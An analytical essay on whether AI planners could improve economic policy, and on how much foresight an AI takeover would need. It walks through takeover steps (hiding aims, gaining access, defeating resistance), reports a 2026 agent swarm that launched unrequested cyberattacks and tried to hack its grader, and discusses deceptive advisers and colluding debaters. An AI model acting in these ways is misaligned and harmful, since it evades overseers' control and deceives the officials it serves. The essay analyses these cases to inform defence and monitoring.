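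In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about AI's benefits, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei asks what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He compares the problem to an air force with too few planes, which gains little from more pilots. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, the laws of physics, and "constraints from humans", such as laws and people's unwillingness to change their habits. He expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time.

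Amodei is less confident about economic policy than about medicine because economies involve so many human constraints. He doubts that an AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, and thinks governments shouldn't hand their economic policy to one that could. But he notes that East Asian planners achieved growth of about 10% a year by getting a few large decisions right, and finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat that. His dream scenario for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. At that rate, an income of $2,000 a year, roughly the average in sub-Saharan Africa, would reach about $12,400 in ten years. With only one of the two sources of growth, it would reach about $5,200.

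The East Asian cases show that good decisions can matter enormously, but they are weaker support than they look. Other governments knew about export-led growth and failed to copy it, often because of the corruption and weak institutions that Amodei mentions, and an AI finance minister would face the same obstacles.

Amodei has since put more weight on what intelligence can achieve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote of "the enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world" and warned that a surprise seizure of power was possible. He still thinks governments are slow, and observes that AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress may take to pass a law.

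The two essays are easier to reconcile than they seem. In 2024 Amodei wrote that many things can't be done without breaking laws or harming people, and that an AI which shared human values wouldn't want to do them. A planner willing to lie to voters, blackmail officials or ignore courts is therefore much less constrained than one that isn't, and has more options at every stage. As a result, slow government procedures may hold back good plans more than bad ones.

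### What governments have tried

Governments have started using AI for policy paperwork. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a system to help write and revise laws, which officials hoped would speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. The British government built a tool called Consult, which sorts the public's responses to proposed policies by theme. The Scottish government tried it on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures, and British ministers reported that it found nearly the same themes as officials.

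The evidence on productivity is mixed. In a trial with 20,000 British civil servants, users of Microsoft's AI assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A smaller evaluation at Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made people more productive. These results measure speed, or agreement with the officials whose judgement a better planner is supposed to improve on, so they don't show whether AI led to better policy.

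Rules about secrecy have also kept AI out of some of the most important decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought observed that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the strongest publicly available models. They want governments to change those rules and train staff early. They also expect some officials to ignore good advice. Politicians could already listen to impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty, personal connections or ideology. Politicians may choose AI systems the same way, and prefer one that flatters them.

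### From planning to takeover

Writers who warn about superintelligence start from the premise that it would plan better than people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed strategizing as one of six "superpowers", and wrote that it would let a system reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition. He imagined a system that improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly once it has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. MIRI similarly expects AI to improve itself and to surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability. Its argument that this would lead to catastrophe also relies on the claim that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones.

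The steps in this kind of story need very different amounts of foresight:

| Step | What the system has to get right | Prediction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Improve itself | How changes to its software affect its abilities | Technical, with quick tests |
| Hide its aims | What its developers look for and would notice | An edge over a few people |
| Gain money, computers and access | Which defences are weak | An edge over the defenders |
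| Defeat organized resistance | How governments and armies respond over weeks or months | An edge over opponents, and some social prediction |
| Pursue its aims for decades | How people and rival systems will behave | Long-range social prediction, unless it can rule by force |

Most of the steps require only an edge over opponents. A strong chess player doesn't know what the board will look like in 30 moves, but is still almost certain to beat a beginner by responding better to whatever the beginner does. Unlike chess, the world has hidden information and no agreed rules, which makes an edge less reliable but also gives a clever player more ways to win.

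Only the last step clearly needs long-range social prediction, and force can replace much of that prediction. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there". Someone who completely controls a prison can predict where the inmates will sleep without understanding them.

A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is some evidence for the step about gaining access. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but not world domination. The incident shows that agents can act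 together against people's wishes, but it is weak evidence that they could defeat an army.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions for every one that anyone else takes. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, but he disagrees with MIRI about whether it would. He calls the argument that AI will inevitably seek power vague and conceptual, and says it rests on many hidden assumptions, such as that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He does think that some models will develop strange and persistent aims, some of them destructive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies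 that govern it.

His view of what the system could do seems more secure than any estimate of its motives. But the choice in "if it chose to" could also be a person's. Amodei describes a "virtual Bismarck", an AI adviser that helps a ruler or a company plan diplomacy and war. Its planning ability would be dangerous even if it followed instructions perfectly.

### Do the limits on prediction protect anyone?

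Anyone who thinks societies are too complex to steer towards a good outcome should also doubt that a takeover would go exactly as planned, since chaos, hidden knowledge and unexpected reactions would disrupt it too. If a takeover requires ten steps and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has only about a 35% chance. MIRI's critics can therefore fairly object to stories in which a superintelligence foresees everything.

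However, an attacker may need far less foresight than a benevolent planner. A government that wants to raise living standards has to get thousands of things roughly right and keep them right for decades, in ways people accept. Someone who only wants control can use any of several routes and doesn't have to care what happens to everyone else.

In January 1917, Vladimir Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell within two months, and Lenin was running the government by November. He had misjudged the timing, but he reacted faster than his opponents when the chance came. Planning an economy was harder than taking power, and within five years his government's seizures of grain had contributed to a famine that killed about five million people.

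Coups also suggest that seizing power doesn't require superhuman foresight. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them succeeded. But most of the plotters already had soldiers, while an AI system would first have to recruit people or gain control of weapons.

An attacker's chances also depend on what happens after a failure. Suppose a system tries to gain control of an important network, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If nobody notices the failures, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If each failure has a 50% chance of getting it shut down for good, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 10%, even though it is just as intelligent. In this example, detection protects people much more than the general unpredictability of society does, which is a reason to spend money on monitoring.

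A careful attacker might respond by waiting until it was nearly certain of success. Waiting would give people more time but make the attacker harder to detect. Amodei argues that defences against the worst uses of AI will need comparably powerful AI, so safety depends partly on no one gaining too large a lead. He warns that a balance of power between governments may not help their citizens, because each government could still use its AI to repress people who have none.

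### Obstacles worth keeping

The obstacles that hinder reformers also hinder tyrants. A dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, and they can refuse to cooperate. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI systems loyal to one person could do those jobs, so it would no longer matter if human staff refused. The need for 70 agreements made the Oakland programme fail, but it would have been a safeguard if the programme had been a plan to arrest the opposition. A system that could get any policy through would remove this protection, which no constitution can fully replace.

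A planner can overcome some obstacles without taking control away from people, by finding deals they freely accept. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI brokers could spot bargains nobody had noticed and help the parties make promises they can't break. If a new railway is worth $500 million to a region and would cost the residents along its route $100 million, a planner that works out who loses and pays them $150 million can win their consent without forcing or tricking anyone.

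Persuasion is harder to constrain. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggests that the model succeeded mostly by giving relevant facts. This is encouraging because it suggests honest argument can change minds. But a system that can predict which facts will sway each voter could also selectively omit facts.

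Some critics think warnings about loss of control benefit AI companies. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that these companies present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated authority over decisions. He thinks this draws attention away from present harms, such as software that dictates the movements of warehouse workers. The companies' interest in an argument doesn't make it false, though it is a reason to examine it closely, and Amodei's 2026 essays call for binding regulation of companies like his own. Still, O'Sullivan is right that the question of who controls a superintelligent planner needs to be addressed before one exists.

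### What can wait for a superintelligence?

One argument for leaving every other problem to an AI that shares human aims is that if we fail to build one, nothing else will matter, and if we succeed, it will solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. They think searching by hand for new drugs is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it far faster, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology.

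Other problems will arrive before a superintelligence can help with them. People could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country, and they would then control the superintelligence when it came. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes before the danger of an AI seizing power by itself, because AI can take over more easily with the help of people who already have some power.

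Some opportunities will also close. Treaties take years to negotiate, and because officials serve fixed terms, the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in office. Early rules on autonomous weapons or outer space could set precedents that last for decades.

Their most original example is a bargain between the United States and China. While neither knows who will build superintelligence first, each might agree that the winner must share the benefits, because most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of something vast to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. A superintelligence could write a much better treaty, but it couldn't restore the uncertainty that would have made both sides want one. The bargain would also need a way to bind the winner, and nobody has one yet.

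The argument is persuasive when delay removes options, but much weaker when people can keep their options open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest doing this deliberately, for instance by agreeing not to send probes beyond the solar system until everyone has had time to think. A government could do the same with some domestic decisions, such as by building a temporary store for nuclear waste now and choosing the permanent site after it has better advice.

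### Checking advice that takes decades to test

Suppose an AI system recommends a pension reform that is meant to produce benefits in 2060. Officials would have to approve or reject it before knowing whether it works, and they may not be able to follow the system's reasoning.

Officials could start by checking the system's record on settled questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a system which forecasts well and solves hard problems with checkable answers could earn trust that extends to more controversial subjects. A good record shows skill on similar questions, but forecasts about next month are weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2060. A record also can't rule out a deceptive adviser that is waiting for a decision worth lying about. If there is a 5% chance that the adviser is deceptive in this way, and a deceptive adviser would answer every small question honestly, a thousand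 good answers would leave the chance at 5%. If it would slip on 1% of small questions, and officials would catch each slip, a hundred clean answers would reduce the chance to about 2%.

Testing long-range forecasts on past events would shorten the wait for results. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention training a system on data in chronological order, so that it forecasts 2016 knowing only what people knew in 2015. They warn that this method could be difficult and ineffective. A system that had read nothing after 1990 could also forecast how the pension reforms of the 1990s would turn out. Even if it did well, the test would cover only decades without superintelligence, so the result may be a poor guide to how well the system would forecast once superintelligence exists.

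The adviser could also predict early results, such as how many people will delay retirement in the first three years. If those predictions fail, officials can stop the policy before the larger costs arrive. But early signs can mislead. Raj Chetty and colleagues followed up a Tennessee experiment on small school classes and found that the benefits of a better kindergarten class faded from test scores within a few years but reappeared in adult earnings. A government that judged such a programme by test scores at age 12 might have cancelled it despite its long-term benefits.

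The great advantage of trials over a track record is that their results don't depend on the adviser's honesty. If officials assign regions at random and collect the data themselves, a deceptive adviser can't easily fake the outcome. But trials are little help with very slow effects, nationwide policies or one-time government decisions.

Officials can also have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The judge doesn't have to understand the whole case. Suppose the adviser says the pension reform will save $50 billion and supports this with four claims. Its rival picks the weakest, the adviser supports that one with four more, and so on. After five rounds they have reached one of 1,024 detailed claims, perhaps about how many nurses retired early last year, and the judge has to check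 only that one. In an idealized version with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle any question in PSPACE, the class that includes Bylander's planning problems.

Real debates would work less well. Many claims about 2060 can't be reduced to facts a judge can look up, and a skilled debater might win with a misleading argument. Rival systems may also share blind spots, especially if companies trained them on similar data. If two independent systems each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time. If half of each system's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss it about 11% of the time. Two systems with a common interest in deceiving people could also collude.

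Outside tests can't fully distinguish an honest AI adviser from one that is waiting to deceive, so people also need to examine how developers build these systems. Amodei has proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can assess training as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to giving this access. Evaluators might then find a hidden aim that the system's advice never revealed, but only if they know what to look for.

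All these checks need people who can still judge a plan. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from the process, because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. If a ministry lets AI do all its forecasting for 20 years, its forecasts may get better every year, but it may end up with nobody who can tell when one is wrong.
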